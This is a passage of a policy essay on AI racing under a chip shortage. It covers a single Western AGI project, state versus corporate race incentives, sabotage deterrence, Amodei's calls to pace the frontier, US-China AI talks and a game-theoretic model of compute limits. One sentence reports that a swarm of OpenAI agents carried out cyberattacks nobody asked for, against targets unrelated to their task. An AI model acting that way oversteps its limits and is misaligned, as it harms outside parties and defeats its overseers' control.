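In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought considers whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but expects the effect to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project may still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems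 and publish safety research to look responsible.

Merging American AI developers into one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. The merged project would have more computing power and perhaps a larger lead, which would let the United States slow down later. During a chip shortage, a merger would be almost the only way to increase computing power that much quickly. Five equal developers that pooled their chips would have five times the computing power of each one alone, an increase that would take about 16 months at the growth rate before the shortage. They would lose some of this gain because their chips are of different types and in different places. China could respond by merging its own developers, and the American lead might then be no larger than before.

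Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The project would be closely tied to the government, outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, and few independent experts would be able to expose abuse. A charter could require the project to sell access and accept outside inspectors, but Forethought argues that a government can drop such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

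### Why governments might race harder than companies

A state may believe that it would lose its independence if it lost an AI race, whereas a company would lose money. This difference is the basis of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to compete for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task, because it could produce weapons that no rival could resist.

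They warn that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind an enemy. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton is said to have set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A company's directors might also take a large risk for profit, but unlike a country, which can't leave its region, they can leave a market.

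Under Tullock's formula, spending on a race depends heavily on how much the competitors value winning. Five companies competing for $10 billion spend $8 billion in total. Two governments together spend half the value each places on winning, so they outspend the companies if that value is more than $16 billion. A government that feared military defeat would value winning at far more than that.

Secrecy would add to the pressure, because armed forces hide what they have, whereas companies publish test results to attract customers and so give rivals a fair idea of how they compare. In the late 1950s American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States had already sped up its own missile programme. A secret project can also outlast the threat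 that justified it. The Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb.

A shortage that began with a war would be the most dangerous case. In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Sosis suggests that a war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, and that leaders might realise how important AI was only once they were fighting. Sosis expects them to then treat AI as a security matter, with secret projects, assassinations, attacks on fabs and data centres, and little room for safety research or coordination. Sosis presents this as speculation, but the United States and China would have stopped most trade by then, and generals on both sides would be asking for every available chip.

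Fear of attack could also slow development, as Sosis acknowledges. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large government project, visible from space and openly aimed at dominance, would invite sabotage by rivals. They expect states to hold back for this reason, as nuclear powers did, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, though they want states to invest in chipmaking and defence.

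A chip shortage would make sabotage more damaging. At the previous growth rate, a project that lost half its chips could replace them in about seven months, but in a shortage it would have to wait until the fabs reopened. This might make governments more careful about provoking each other, but it might also tempt one to strike first, because a single successful attack could put a rival behind for years. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here, since a country that loses a data centre to a cyberattack may not know whom to blame, and the attacker may not expect retaliation.

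### Public contracts alongside private competition

The US government has so far been a customer of competing private developers. In July 2025 its Defense Department offered contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One such contract is worth less than 1% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reached in early 2026. Developers that depend on commercial customers for nearly all their revenue will continue to compete for them, and will compete for government contracts as well.

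Government policy in 2026 also favoured this arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House to agree on an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, show optimism and police themselves. Such light demands suggest that the administration did not want to take over AI development.

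Under a mixed system, a company that considered slowing down could face pressure both from investors who want growth every quarter and from defence officials who want to stay ahead of China. But a developer with several kinds of customer depends less on any one of them and can refuse a job it considers unsafe.

A war could quickly shift AI development from commercial to military goals. In February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production without buying the carmakers, which made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines until the war ended. A government at war over Taiwan could do something similar by reserving most installed computing power for defence, which would replace the commercial race with a military one. If an earthquake or trade dispute caused the shortage, officials would have much less reason to go that far, and companies would probably keep competing, with some chips set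 aside for public use.

### AI leaders ask for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asked the whole industry to slow down for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, against targets unrelated to their task.

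Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said the second would need government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

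In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up. The split partly follows commercial interest. Developers that agreed on a pace could spend less racing each other, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips. Karpf raises a similar doubt about Amodei, whose company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

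Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic then delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Its shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and a few days after the announcement they were well above their offer price. This is some evidence that shareholders don't punish every pause, though we can't tell from a few days' trading how investors would react to a year's delay.

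In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. The essay also describes how companies compete for staff on safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. Amodei is an executive with a stake in the argument, but his account gives a reason to expect that competition for staff in a chip shortage would encourage safer practices as well as haste.

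Amodei leads an AI company and wants a slower commercial race, but he still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts the argument for staying ahead of China.

A chip shortage might provide some of the time that Amodei wants. The September essay says that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their systems safer. A two-year shortage would be about 17 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. But the shortage would slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on new chips, and AI systems that improve their own software need fewer of them. Developers that were losing money might also cut safety staff, and then the extra time would do little good.

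### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at two summits that autumn. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping asked for safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

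Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, though the US had tightened its chip export rules just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they remained far apart on international rules.

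The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also said that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, and that this understanding was unrelated to the competition between the United States and China (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

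The talks are modest evidence that rival governments can discuss AI while they compete. But the governments agreed on how armies should use AI, and neither has to slow its AI development to keep that agreement. They would find a limit on training or computing power much harder to accept, because the side that expected to win the race would give up more.

### Would a drought make limits easier to agree?

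In a chip shortage, a promise not to expand would cost little, because nobody could expand quickly anyway. Cheating would also bring less. A simple repeated game shows why this matters. Two governments each gain 3 a year if both respect a limit and 1 a year if both race. A government that cheats gains more for one year, an amount T, and then 1 a year from then on, because its rival stops cooperating. It does better to respect the limit if it values next year's gains, as a fraction of this year's, at

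(T − 3) ÷ (T − 1)

or more. That fraction is lower for an impatient government, or for one that doubts the agreement will last.

| Situation | Cheat's gain in the first year (T) | Value it must place on next year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chip supply | 5 | 50% |
| Drought | 3.5 | 20% |
| One side's fabs reopen first | 9 | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. A government that values next year 60% as much as this year would respect the limit during the shortage but break it if its own fabs reopened first. A rival that expects this will prepare to break the limit too, so a limit that looks easy to agree on in the first year may be close to collapse by the third.

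In a similar case, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in 1922 to fix the size of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. Like fabs, battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The treaty held for more than a decade before Japan left at the end of 1936, but the navies competed instead in heavy cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. A limit on chips would probably shift competition to software in the same way, and inspectors can't see better algorithms from outside a data centre.

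Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work if nobody could check. A chip shortage would solve part of the checking problem, because factories would make so few new chips that inspectors could track most of them. It would not help inspectors find out what either side was doing with the chips it already had.

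Whether the United States and China would agree to limit new chips would depend largely on which expected to recover first. If Taiwan's fabs were gone and China's were still running, Beijing would have little reason to accept a limit, and Washington would hesitate to sign one that froze its own rebuilding. Sosis is unsure but thinks the United States might keep its advantage even then, because it has more chips installed and some advanced production at home. That uncertainty could help, because two governments that each fear coming second have a reason to set limits on future installations while production is still close to zero. They would be most likely to talk after an earthquake or during a trade dispute, and least likely during a war over Taiwan, when each side would be trying to destroy or capture the factories the agreement would cover.
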